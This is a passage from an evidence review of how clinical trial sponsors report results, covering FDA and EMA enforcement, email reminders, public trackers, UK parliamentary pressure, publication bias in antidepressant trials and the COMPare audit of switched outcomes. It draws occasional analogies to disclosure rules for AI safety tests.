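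Nobody can test the claim about fines directly, because there has been no period with fines to compare. The best available evidence is how sponsors respond to the FDA's letters. The FDA describes its pre-notices as very effective, and sponsors had resolved all five of the notices issued by December 2023. Only eight of 232 pre-notices led to a notice, although the agency closed some cases because the company no longer existed. But a letter is both a threat and a reminder, so sponsors that had forgotten the deadline would respond to it, as would those hoping to escape attention. The letters' success therefore does not show which kind of sponsor is more common.

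Lawyers who advise sponsors mostly attribute late results to forgetfulness. Wicks and Clissold say the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it was. They have an interest in saying so, but the strong link between experience and compliance supports their explanation. All sponsors faced the same negligible risk of a fine, so enforcement alone cannot explain why large ones did so much better than small ones. In the April 2026 announcement, however, FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". The audits cannot establish how often that happens because they count missing results without showing whether those results were unfavourable.

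Before 2017, sponsors who didn't post results on time could more plausibly say they were unsure whether the law covered their trials than they can now. DeVito and colleagues counted only trials that the registry's own data showed to be covered, and the results of most of them were late or missing.

These explanations overlap. A university that expected a fine would have more reason to hire someone to track its deadlines, and a regulator that could easily see who was in breach would need fewer staff to enforce the law. Most plausibly, poor organisation causes many of the individual failures, and the lack of penalties lets sponsors stay poorly organised. If so, reminders should recover a good share of the missing results, and penalties would matter most for sponsors that ignore the reminders.

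The FDA's difficulty comes partly from how Congress and the agencies defined which trials the law covers. Whether a trial is covered can depend on confidential files, so staff must spend time on each case before the FDA can send a letter. Califf, who co-wrote the 2015 audit before he first led the FDA, now urges institutions to post results for all their trials, partly because this would end the confusion over which ones must report. A registry of AI safety tests could require results for every registered test from the start and show the due date in a public field.

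## What raised reporting rates: reminders, report cards and public rankings

An email reminder should recover many missing results if sponsors miss deadlines mostly because they forget. Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested this in a randomised trial, *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results*. They identified completed trials that lacked the results US law required, and emailed a reminder of the law to the people responsible for some of them. All were phase IV trials, which study products already on the market, and each had at least one US site, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials. The email looked like a survey, so it put less pressure on recipients than a letter from the FDA would.

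After three months, 19% of the trials in the reminder group had results on the registry, against 13% in the control group. After six months, the figures were 24% and 14% (Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2025, *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*). If the email had only sped up results that were already coming, the control group should eventually have caught up, but by six months the gap had grown from 6 to 10 percentage points. About three-quarters of the trials in the reminder group still had no results.

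The FDA's reminders of March 2026 covered more than 3,000 trials. If they have the same effect, they would bring in about 300 extra sets of results in six months. A message from the regulator might work better than one that looks like a survey, but sponsors whose results were still overdue in 2026 may be harder to persuade.

Franzen and colleagues also describe a 2023 doctoral thesis by Bieselt on the German trial registry, where many researchers start a registration but leave it as a draft. Researchers who received an email had completed 11% of their drafts five weeks later, compared with 4% for those who received none. The comparison is useful, but Franzen and colleagues do not describe it as randomised, and completing a registration is easier than writing up results.

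### Report cards and dedicated staff

Franzen and colleagues tried giving researchers more detailed feedback. In 2022 they emailed 92 investigators at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, responsible for 155 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Each investigator received a one-page card for each of their trials, showing whether the trial team had registered it before it began, posted summary results, published a paper, linked the paper to the registry entry and made the paper free to read. The card pointed to instructions for fixing whatever was missing, and a separate sheet explained the laws and guidelines. Franzen's team told the investigators in a covering letter that it would check the trials again after three months, and it sent three follow-up emails.

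Within a year, investigators had added a registry link for only six of the 102 trials that had a publication, and had posted summary results for one of those six. Most of the 37 survey respondents liked the material, and 73% found the information sheet valuable, but only 49% agreed that the report cards helped them improve their own trial's transparency.

The study had no control group because the sample was too small. Some of the trials had ended eight years earlier, and the researchers could not reach 36 of the 128 investigators they first tried to contact. Those who replied complained of unclear rules and obstructive bureaucracy. Only five of the 18 corrections investigators sent in were valid, so some investigators evidently misunderstood what the card was measuring. Franzen and colleagues suggest that reminders may work better during a study or soon after it ends. Timing would matter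 even more for an AI filter, since the team that tested it may have moved on within months.

Hiring dedicated staff may raise reporting rates more than providing information does. At Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine, 339 of 774 trials (44%) were out of compliance with registration and reporting rules in 2015. By 2020 the figure was 32 of 1,304 (2%). *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports that the school hired three dedicated staff and adopted a formal policy between those years. This is a before-and-after comparison at one institution, and Keyes works there. The Final Rule also took effect during this period, which gave every US university a new reason to correct its records. Still, the drop was far larger than any improvement the emails achieved.

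### The European rule and its public tracker

The European rule in those years was simpler than the US law. Sponsors had to enter every drug trial conducted in an EU country since 2004 on the EU Clinical Trials Register, and a 2012 guideline required them to post results there within 12 months of the trial's end. The main exemption was for phase I trials, unless they belonged to a plan for testing the drug in children. The register's software was late, so sponsors had until 21 December 2016 to comply.

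Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, downloaded the register in January 2018 and found 7,274 trials with results due. Sponsors had posted results for 49.5% of them. The rate was 68.1% for companies and 11.0% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors. Adjusted for other features of the trials, including how many trials the sponsor ran, the odds of reporting were about 23 times as high for companies as for non-commercial sponsors. The US audit by DeVito and colleagues found a ratio of about three, though that audit covered only on-time reporting.

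The true European rate was probably lower than 49.5%. Goldacre and colleagues excluded 3,392 trials that sponsors had marked as finished without giving an end date, because nobody could tell whether the results were due. Sponsors had posted results for only 22% of the otherwise eligible trials in that group. If nearly all of those were due, the overall rate would fall to about 41%. A sponsor could therefore keep a trial out of the count by leaving its end date blank. A registry of AI safety tests could prevent this by refusing entries without a date or treating them as overdue.

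Goldacre and colleagues also built a website, the EU Trials Tracker, to repeat the audit every month. It shows each named sponsor's reporting rate, rank and trials with missing results. Among sponsors with more than 50 registered trials, drug companies took most of the top places and universities most of the bottom ones.

By September 2023 the tracker showed that sponsors had reported 84% of due trials, up from 50% in January 2018. The ranking may not account for the whole rise, because other people were pressing the same sponsors at the same time.

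### UK universities after Parliament's letters

In 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into missing trial results. In January 2019 its chair wrote to more than fifty UK universities and other public bodies that sponsored trials, asking them to post all missing results from drug trials by the summer. The chair said the committee would then hold a public hearing and invite persistent offenders to explain themselves.

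*Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) used the tracker to follow 20 major universities. Their average reporting rate rose from 29% in October 2018 to 91% in June 2021, and every university ended above 70%.

Those averages give each university equal weight, and in 2018 eight of the 20 had three or fewer trials due. Adding up the trials in the paper's data gives a smaller rise, from 119 of 232 (51%) to 737 of 796 (93%), but that still means more than 600 additional sets of results. The number of trials due also more than tripled. Many had reached their deadline, but universities probably also corrected records that wrongly listed finished trials as ongoing. Such a correction lowers a university's rate until it posts the results.

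The universities' written policies changed much less, so an audit of policies alone would have missed much of the improvement. Keestra and colleagues scored the policies out of seven against international good practice, and the average rose from 2.8 to 4.6. Southampton scored zero both times, yet by 2021 it had posted results for seven of its eight due trials. Imperial College London did not change its policy but told the researchers that it had begun running workshops and sending reminders.

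### How much the tracker can claim

The tracker ranked universities across Europe, but Parliament wrote only to the British ones. Keestra and colleagues cite an estimate that 26 major European research institutions had reported an average of 28% of their due trials. A separate study, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2021), found that the universities had posted results on the US registry for about 10% of 1,634 trials that had finished more than 13 months earlier. Neither the European rule nor the committee's letters applied to that registry.

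| Group | Duty to post results | Public ranking | Letters from Parliament | Results posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK universities, EU register, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 91% |
| 26 major European institutions, EU register | Yes | Yes | No | 28% |
| UK universities, US registry, 2020 | Rarely | No | No | 10% |

The difference between 28% and 91% is the best evidence that the ranking was not enough by itself, but it does not come from a controlled experiment. UK universities may have started from a higher rate, and British campaigners and researchers were also pressing them. The difference between 10% and 28% could be due to the duty, the ranking or both. Some trials on the US registry may also have had results posted elsewhere.

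In September 2018, the month Goldacre's audit came out, Pink Sheet's *EMA Targets Sponsors That Post Trial Results Too Late* reported that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also planned to chase late sponsors. National regulators in six countries later began prompting them too, according to RAPS's *EU regulators start actively prompting trial sponsors to make results public*. The campaign group TranspariMED called those efforts "remarkably successful". Four other national agencies appeared to be doing little or nothing.

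Most likely, the tracker did little to shame universities directly but made it much easier for others to put pressure on them. It listed missing results trial by trial, which gave committees the information they needed to question a university about them. Keestra and colleagues give Parliament most of the credit. Their co-author Till Bruckner founded TranspariMED, which had campaigned on the issue, so they had some stake in finding that political pressure works.

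The universities also did roughly what the letters asked and little more. The committee had asked only about drug trials, and reporting of other kinds of trial on the US registry stayed low. Universities in California show a similar pattern. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) found registry results for 46% of 1,091 trials. US law required results from only 92 of the trials, and only two of those had overdue results that a California university was responsible for reporting. A ranking of AI developers that counted only whether they had published a system card would probably lead them to publish system cards, but not necessarily to disclose known gaps in them.

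Naming individual institutions has had mixed results in the United States. The news outlet STAT published compliance figures for 40 named institutions, and Keyes and colleagues say that a 2020 follow-up showed large gains at those institutions. More recently, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) used a US version of the tracker to identify and contact sponsors with many overdue trials. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, and that some sponsors got worse. There was no comparison group, and a change that small could easily have happened without the outreach.

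### Pressure from funders

A funder can withhold money, which a campaign group or a parliamentary committee generally can't do. The NIH had this power over US universities for years, but a federal inspector general concluded in an August 2022 audit that it had not ensured that all the trials it funded, including those run by its own scientists, met the reporting rules. The NIH responded by promising more communication and, "if needed, enforcement actions". It has since sent more than 300 letters about possible non-compliance to the organisations it funds.

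Keyes and colleagues measured whether universities had prepared to report results, but do not say how many missing results the letters produced. Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues (2018) had surveyed 366 US academic organisations in the winter of 2016–17 for *Clinical trial registration and reporting*. Only 35% had a policy on reporting results, and just one had ever penalised an investigator for breaking the rules. Among those that assigned staff to the work, the median staffing was 0.08 of a full-time post, or about three hours a week. When Keyes and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, 68% had a policy and the median staffing was half a post.

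Some of that growth reflects who answered. The second survey went to 249 of the original respondents and got 162 replies, including one from every major federally designated cancer centre, which have more staff for this work. The survey also closed only 13 months after the audit, too soon to credit the NIH's letters with changes that had been building since 2017. It is fair to conclude that universities are better equipped than before, and that the threat to their funding may be one of several reasons.

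### What the European Medicines Agency began in 2026

A new EU law took effect in 2022 and moved trials to a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System. Sponsors must now post both a scientific summary and one for lay readers. TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a 2026 study of the first 234 trials due to report there. Sponsors had failed to make substantive results public for 98 of them and had reported another 20 late. The improvement in reporting on the old register evidently did not carry over to every sponsor on the new one.

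In June 2026 Health Action International (2026) and other health groups wrote to the chair of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) management board about weak compliance. The EMA's reply of 2 July, *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), lists reminders by email as well as inside the registry, clearer instructions, a system for tracking overdue results by country, and a promise to publish figures every quarter. It does not mention fines or a public list of late sponsors. The letter explains that the EMA runs the registry, while the member states supervise trials and were "considering further measures". Any penalties are therefore up to national authorities.

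Until recently, one national regulator could not identify which results were overdue (Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*), so the better tracking may matter more than it sounds. Bruckner notes that the reminders do not seem to escalate, for instance to a formal warning by post.

The EMA's first published figures show that fewer than 10% of due trials lack results, whereas the study earlier in the year had put the share without substantive results at 42%. This difference should not be attributed to a few months of emails, because regulators do not appear to check whether an uploaded document contains everything the law requires, and earlier research found that some lacked basic outcome data. A team in Poland is building an independent dashboard that breaks down reporting by sponsor, and its overall rate also differs from the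 EMA's. Bruckner suggests that this may be because outsiders cannot see which sponsors have been given extensions.

### Size of effect and strength of evidence

The best-tested measure had a modest effect, and the largest improvements came from places where several things changed at once.

| Measure | Change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Email reminder about results | 24% posted, against 14% without it | Good: randomised, but only for one kind of trial |
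| Email reminder about draft registrations | 11% completed, against 4% | Fair: has a comparison group, but covers an easier task |
| Individual report cards | One trial of 155 posted results | Weak: no control group, and old trials |
| Dedicated staff and a formal policy | Non-compliance fell from 44% to 2% | Weak to fair: one institution, before and after |
| Public ranking with parliamentary pressure | From 51% to 93% of due trials at 20 universities | Fair: large change and rough comparisons, but several causes |
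| Public ranking alone | No separate estimate | Weak: 28% at institutions without the parliamentary pressure |
| Letters from a funder | No reporting rate available | Very weak |
| EMA measures of 2026 | Under 10% now missing, with no comparable earlier figure | Very weak so far |

The British case also suggests that weak compliance can improve without fines. After the committee threatened universities with an awkward public hearing, most of them posted nearly everything that was due. Universities depend on public money and their reputations, so a similar threat may not work on a small, little-known safety vendor. It is more likely to work on frontier developers, which are few and well known.

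## Publication bias in medicine before and after trials had to be registered

A sponsor can post every required result in a registry and still leave a misleading record in medical journals, where doctors are more likely to look. To find out whether registration changed that record, researchers need a complete list of trials, including unpublished ones. The FDA had such a list for drugs on the US market long before the public did.

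A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application for approval. The protocol must specify in advance what will be measured and how it will be analyzed. The company later submits the results of that analysis with the raw data, and FDA statisticians check them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these FDA files with what journals had published.

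### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

The team examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as positive, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the 51 published trials appeared successful, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

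The drugs also looked more effective in the journals. The *effect size* is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary. It was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the published effect size was 11% to 69% higher.

Leaving out trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way journal articles presented the remaining trials raised it to 0.41. Turner and colleagues separated the two by calculating the effect from the FDA's own numbers for only the published trials. In all 11 misleading articles, the main planned result was not significant. Nine omitted it, and two put a more favorable one ahead of it. People can use a trial registry to find missing trials, but someone has to compare each article with its protocol to find misreported results.

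The study could not establish whether companies never submitted the failed trials or journals rejected them. Requiring companies to publish in journals would be unfair to a company whose paper every editor had rejected, which is one reason to require results in a registry instead.

### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise, under the same main title, with four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

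| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 36 | 15 |
| Of these, published as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| Of these, published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Of these, not published | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 2022 paper counts the older trials slightly differently, and reports that open publication of non-positive trials rose from 11% to 47%. The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The proportional inflation fell less, from about 32% to 21%, because the newer drugs had weaker effects. A second analysis found no inflation for the newer drugs, but it included only doses the FDA had clearly approved. Sponsors had less to hide about these doses because they had done well in trials.

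The average also hides large differences between drugs. For the two approved in 2013, sponsors reported every trial openly. For vilazodone, approved in 2011, journals had published two trials, both positive. The FDA had five more, all negative, which one review called "astonishingly unfavorable".

None of those five vilazodone trials has a registry number in the paper's list. All six unpublished trials lack one, and all 22 trials that have one were published in journals. Among the non-positive trials, sponsors openly reported six of the eight that have a number and one of the seven that don't.

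This is what one would expect if registration worked, but a decision not to publish could also have led companies not to register. By the mid-2000s, leading journals required registration, so a company that had already decided not to publish a finished trial had no reason to register it. The unregistered trials were probably also older.

### The journal editors' rule of 2005

That demand came from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several of the leading medical journals. In 2004 the committee announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials starting from 1 July 2005, and investigators with older trials had until 13 September to register them, according to Oostrom (2024) in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. Each entry had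 to include the trial's outcomes, sample size and funding sources, according to McCredie (2015) in *Are we there yet?*. ClinicalTrials.gov had attracted few entries since opening in 2000, but in 2005 registrations rose by 73% in five months.

This happened without any regulator issuing a fine. The FDA has to go through a long process to fine anyone, whereas an editor only has to ask for a registration number, which the author is responsible for having. Sponsors also want editors to publish their trials, because sales representatives show journal articles to doctors. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million, so running one that no good journal will print is an expensive mistake.

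Refusing to publish unregistered trials also works better than a fine because sponsors must act before they know the result. A sponsor can post results late, but it cannot register a trial in advance once the first patient has enrolled. To keep the option of publishing a success, it must also register the trials that will turn out to be failures, and outsiders can then ask what happened to them.

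But journal editors can refuse an unregistered trial only if someone submits it. A sponsor that doesn't want to publish a bad result loses nothing if journals refuse it, so the rule makes failed trials easier to discover but doesn't force anyone to publish them. Editors also compete for papers, and one who rejects a good unregistered trial may see it published in a rival journal.

Enforcement was loose. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012, more than seven years after the rule began. Investigators had never registered 47% of them. Even among the 268 trials in journals that endorsed the committee's policy, 31% were unregistered and another 38% were registered late. The figure for late registration is conservative, because the study counted trials registered up to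 a month after they started as on time.

Compliance has improved since, at least in some fields. Of 362 trials published in gastroenterology and liver journals from 2017 to 2021, investigators had registered 249 (69%) in advance, according to *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*.

AI safety products have no single equivalent of a medical journal, but a large buyer or a cloud marketplace could play a similar role by refusing filters unless the vendor had registered their tests beforehand. Like the journal editors, it would be tempted to make an exception whenever a filter with unregistered tests looked better than the others.

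### Neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the 2007 Act

In *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018) examined 142 trials that supported the FDA's approval of 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2014. The 2007 Act, which legally required trials to be registered and their results posted, covered 41 of these trials. The other 101 were too early to be covered.

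After the Act, the share of trials that were registered rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with posted results rose from 10% to 100%. In both periods, sponsors published every positive trial with an accurate conclusion. Before the Act, 10 of the 29 non-positive trials were unpublished and seven had misleading articles. Afterwards, all six non-positive trials were published in journals, one of them in a misleading article.

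The fall from 17 in 29 to one in six is uncertain because the later group has only six trials. If the Act had made no difference and the 18 badly reported trials were scattered at random among all 35 non-positive ones, the later group would contain at most one of them about 8% of the time. Zou and colleagues used a different test, comparing non-positive trials with positive ones in each period, and got a clearer result, with a *p*-value of 0.01. Still, one more misleading article would have doubled the later rate to a third.

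The sample also shows companies at their most cooperative, because the study covered only drugs that won approval. The FDA already held the results of those trials and publishes its reviews of approved drugs, so a company had little to gain by hiding a failed trial from the journals. The wider audit by DeVito and colleagues, which included universities, found far lower compliance. The study also adds less to the antidepressant findings than it may seem to, because three of the four newer antidepressants are among its 37 drugs.

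Zou and colleagues acknowledge that other pressures, such as academic campaigns for open data, may have contributed. The editors' rule had also come into force only two years before the Act. The researchers doubt that the rule explains the rise in posted results, which is reasonable because the editors never asked for results in a registry.

### Large heart trials with fewer successes

Registration may also change which result investigators present as the main one. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, stroke and related conditions, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000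 onwards.

Unpublished failures cannot easily explain the fall in the share of successful trials after 2000, because trials of this size nearly always get published. If more failures had gone unpublished then, the share of successes would have risen. Kaplan and Irvin favor the explanation that investigators used to measure many outcomes and feature whichever came out best, until registration made them declare the primary outcome.

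The later trials' other measurements support this. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, which is close to the rate among the earlier trials.

However, the investigators had registered these trials before publication, not necessarily before the trials began. Funding for 18 of the 25 started before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, and only one of those 18 found a benefit. The drop was just as steep, then, among trials that nobody could have registered there at the start. Registering midway can still fix the outcome measure before anyone sees the data, but it is a weaker commitment, and many of these trials may have had a firm protocol anyway.

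Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations. For example, tougher comparisons do not explain the change, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. They concede that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin state that they cannot show registration caused the change.

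### Comparing registered and unregistered trials

All these studies compare an earlier period with a later one, and drug research also changed in other ways between the two. Companies faced lawsuits over hidden trials, and the 2008 antidepressant study attracted wide attention. Trials also grew. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of 440 patients, against 148 in the older ones, and a big trial is harder to overlook. Size did not guarantee publication, though, since three of the six unpublished newer trials had more than 480 patients. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but allow that much of the improvement might have happened without them.

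Comparing trials from the same period can avoid this problem. In Odutayo's sample, 52% of registered trials were positive, compared with 61% of unregistered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and other features, registered trials were 13% less likely to report a positive finding. But the difference was almost the same for trials registered late as for those registered on time. Late registration cannot constrain investigators in the same way, so the gap may mostly reflect the kind of researcher who registers. The study counted only published trials, so it could not show whether registration led to more negative results being published.

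Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for a more specific sign of manipulation. Honest results should not cluster just below a *p*-value of 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. In 1,206 trials that sponsors registered after the start, primary results just below 0.05 were about 54% more common than results just above it. In 3,604 trials registered in advance, they detected no such excess.

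The difference persisted when the analysis compared trials by the same sponsor, which makes it harder to attribute to honest companies registering early. Secondary outcomes, where less money is at stake, showed no jump in either group. This is probably the best evidence that advance registration restrains the people who report results. But it comes from an unusually careful minority, since only 9.5% of the eligible trials had posted an exact *p*-value for a primary outcome. Sponsors also still chose when to register.

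Albert Fang, Grant Gordon and Macartan Humphreys tested the editors' rule directly by comparing the share of *p*-values just below 0.05 in medical journals before and after 2005. They first registered their analysis plan and invited the public to guess the result, as Gelman (2014) reported on his blog. Fang and his colleagues found no evidence that the rule had affected publication bias, according to Decker and Ottaviani. A weak effect on the literature as a whole is not surprising, given how many unregistered trials the journals continued to publish.

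Oostrom's study is the most relevant to AI, where companies mostly test their own products. She compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a product looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved, and selective publication seemed to explain most of that difference. The sponsor's advantage shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials. It kept shrinking after the 2007 Act, so Oostrom could not separate the effect of registration from the effects of compulsory results reporting and changing norms.

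There is stronger evidence that registration discourages investigators from choosing a flattering outcome than that it gets failed trials published. The largest improvements came where sponsors also had to post their results and a regulator already knew them.

### Trials that are registered but still hard to read

Registration at least lets outsiders count the trials whose results are missing. Oostrom found 163 antidepressant trials that met her criteria and that sponsors had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2006 and 2010. Her data included results for only 23% of these 163 trials, although it was built on a review that had searched for published and unpublished trials up to 2015.

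Posted results can be selective too. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Dechartres, Bond and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,823 late-stage trials with results in the registry. Half gave a *p*-value or an estimate of the treatment's effect for the main outcome, and 60% of those results were statistically significant. The other half gave only separate figures for each group of patients, without comparing them. The researchers could calculate the comparison for 929 of these trials, and only 37% were significant. They could not calculate it for another 494, often because the sponsor had left out a necessary number.

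A reader who relied on the ready-made comparisons would have put the success rate at 60%, but the rate was 51% across all the trials for which a comparison could be calculated. US law requires appropriate tests of significance, so some of these omissions may have been breaches, but a registry entry that includes a table looks complete even without the tests. An AI developer could leave a similar gap by posting how many harmful requests its filter blocked in each family but not how many were tried. A disclosure rule for filters would have to require both numbers.

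## The COMPare audit of switched outcomes in five medical journals

Investigators can register a trial, publish it and still switch its outcomes. In 2015 a team at the University of Oxford started a project called COMPare to measure how often this happened in leading journals and to get each case corrected. Ben Goldacre, who later built the EU Trials Tracker, led the project.

### Why switching matters

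Suppose a drug does nothing and the investigators measure ten independent outcomes. Each outcome has a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Half of these flukes would make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one fluke in the drug's favour is 22%, compared with 2.5% if the investigators had committed to a single outcome.

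Real outcomes are usually correlated, which lowers the 40%. But many trials measure more than ten outcomes, and the ones COMPare checked had planned an average of about 14.

Investigators can also get different answers by redefining one outcome. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large effect, to 0.94, almost none, and the *p*-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis did not show that the original investigators had picked a definition to suit their results, but other evidence suggests that some investigators do. In a 2009 study that the paper cites, 46 of 147 properly registered trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The researchers could determine the direction of the change in 23 of those trials, and in 19 of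 the 23 it favoured a significant result.

### How the team checked each trial

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) examined all 67 trials published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials. Under CONSORT, authors should report every prespecified outcome and "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons".

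For each trial, a researcher looked for a public protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, used the last version of the registry entry from before that date. The researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and noted any reported outcome that was not in the plan. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. Assessing a trial took one to seven hours.

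The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared the change, whatever the reason for it. For every trial with undeclared changes, the team sent the journal a correction letter for publication, without speculating about motives or harm to patients. The team also put its working online so that authors and editors could challenge it.

### What was missing and what the journals did about it

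Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction letter. Their reports left out 386 of 915 planned outcomes and added 365 others without identifying them as new.

| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a letter | Planned outcomes missing | Outcomes silently added | Letters published | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 5 | 36 of 58 | 32 | 5 | None (online) |
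| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 13 of 40 | 25 | 2 | None (online) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 37 of 133 | 53 | 0 | – |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 86 of 252 | 192 | 16 | 150 days |
| NEJM | 22 | 20 | 214 of 432 | 63 | 0 | – |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 386 of 915 | 365 | 23 | 104 days |

The 87% probably overstates how many of these papers could mislead a doctor, because one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. The team also did not examine whether the changes made the treatments look better. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome altogether.

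The *BMJ* and *Annals* published too few trials in those six weeks for a fair comparison. NEJM accounts for more than half of the missing outcomes, yet its papers included all 28 planned primary outcomes somewhere. NEJM had public protocols for 19 of its 22 trials, while *The Lancet* had them for three of 24. The plans for NEJM trials listed about 18 secondary outcomes each, twice as many as those for *Lancet* trials. NEJM may look worse partly because its trials had more detailed plans, which gave authors more outcomes to leave out and auditors more omissions to find.

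*NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters sent to them. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit letters about a paper, then took five months on average to publish COMPare's. Only one of the 58 trials, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes.

### The dispute with editors and authors

Editors at *Annals* objected that a trial's original plan can be wrong, and wrote that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that plans sometimes need to change, because patients may enrol too slowly, or another trial may reveal a safety problem or a better way to measure the effect. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT allows such changes as long as the authors declare them. In the trials COMPare audited, authors had declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added. The COMPare team added two unplanned outcomes to its own study and declared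 them in the paper.

*Annals* also found no discrepancies that would change how readers should interpret its trials. Many switched outcomes may not affect interpretation, but readers cannot tell which ones do unless authors disclose the switches.

*NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but the audited papers included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

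NEJM also challenged the team's accuracy, giving journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six, and pointed out that the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it. The team accepted only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded, both found through feedback on its published data. This 0.26% error rate is best read as a minimum, because it includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, and the team was judging disputes about its own work.

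A companion *COMPare* paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from trial authors. Twenty teams responded to the 23 published letters, and eight clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy.

One team objected to counting the same measurement at several time points as separate outcomes. CONSORT rightly counts them separately, since investigators could otherwise report whichever time point looked best. But this makes the totals sensitive to a few papers. That team's trial contributed 21 of the 25 silently added outcomes in the *BMJ*, so the number of trials affected is more informative than the number of outcomes.

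The authors' best argument came from the investigators behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood pressure drugs. They said they had settled their outcomes before unblinding the data, when they could not yet see which patients had received which drug. If so, the results could not have guided their choice. But readers can only check such a claim if they know about the change, and this trial had several conflicting sets of "prespecified" outcomes in different places.

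Editors often blamed the registries for discrepancies like these. *JAMA* said that inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people overseeing the registries. *Annals* preferred to rely on protocols, although none of its five trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol. One of its papers listed the protocol as available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that the protocol was confidential. *Annals* later began requiring authors to supply protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

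Three teams of authors conceded a mistake but misidentified it. They thought they should have updated the registry entry to match what they reported, which would have made the switch harder to detect.

### Changes made before publication

A sponsor can edit a registry entry at any time. If the sponsor changes the primary outcome during the trial and then reports the new outcome, the paper will match the current entry, and only the earlier, dated versions will show the change.

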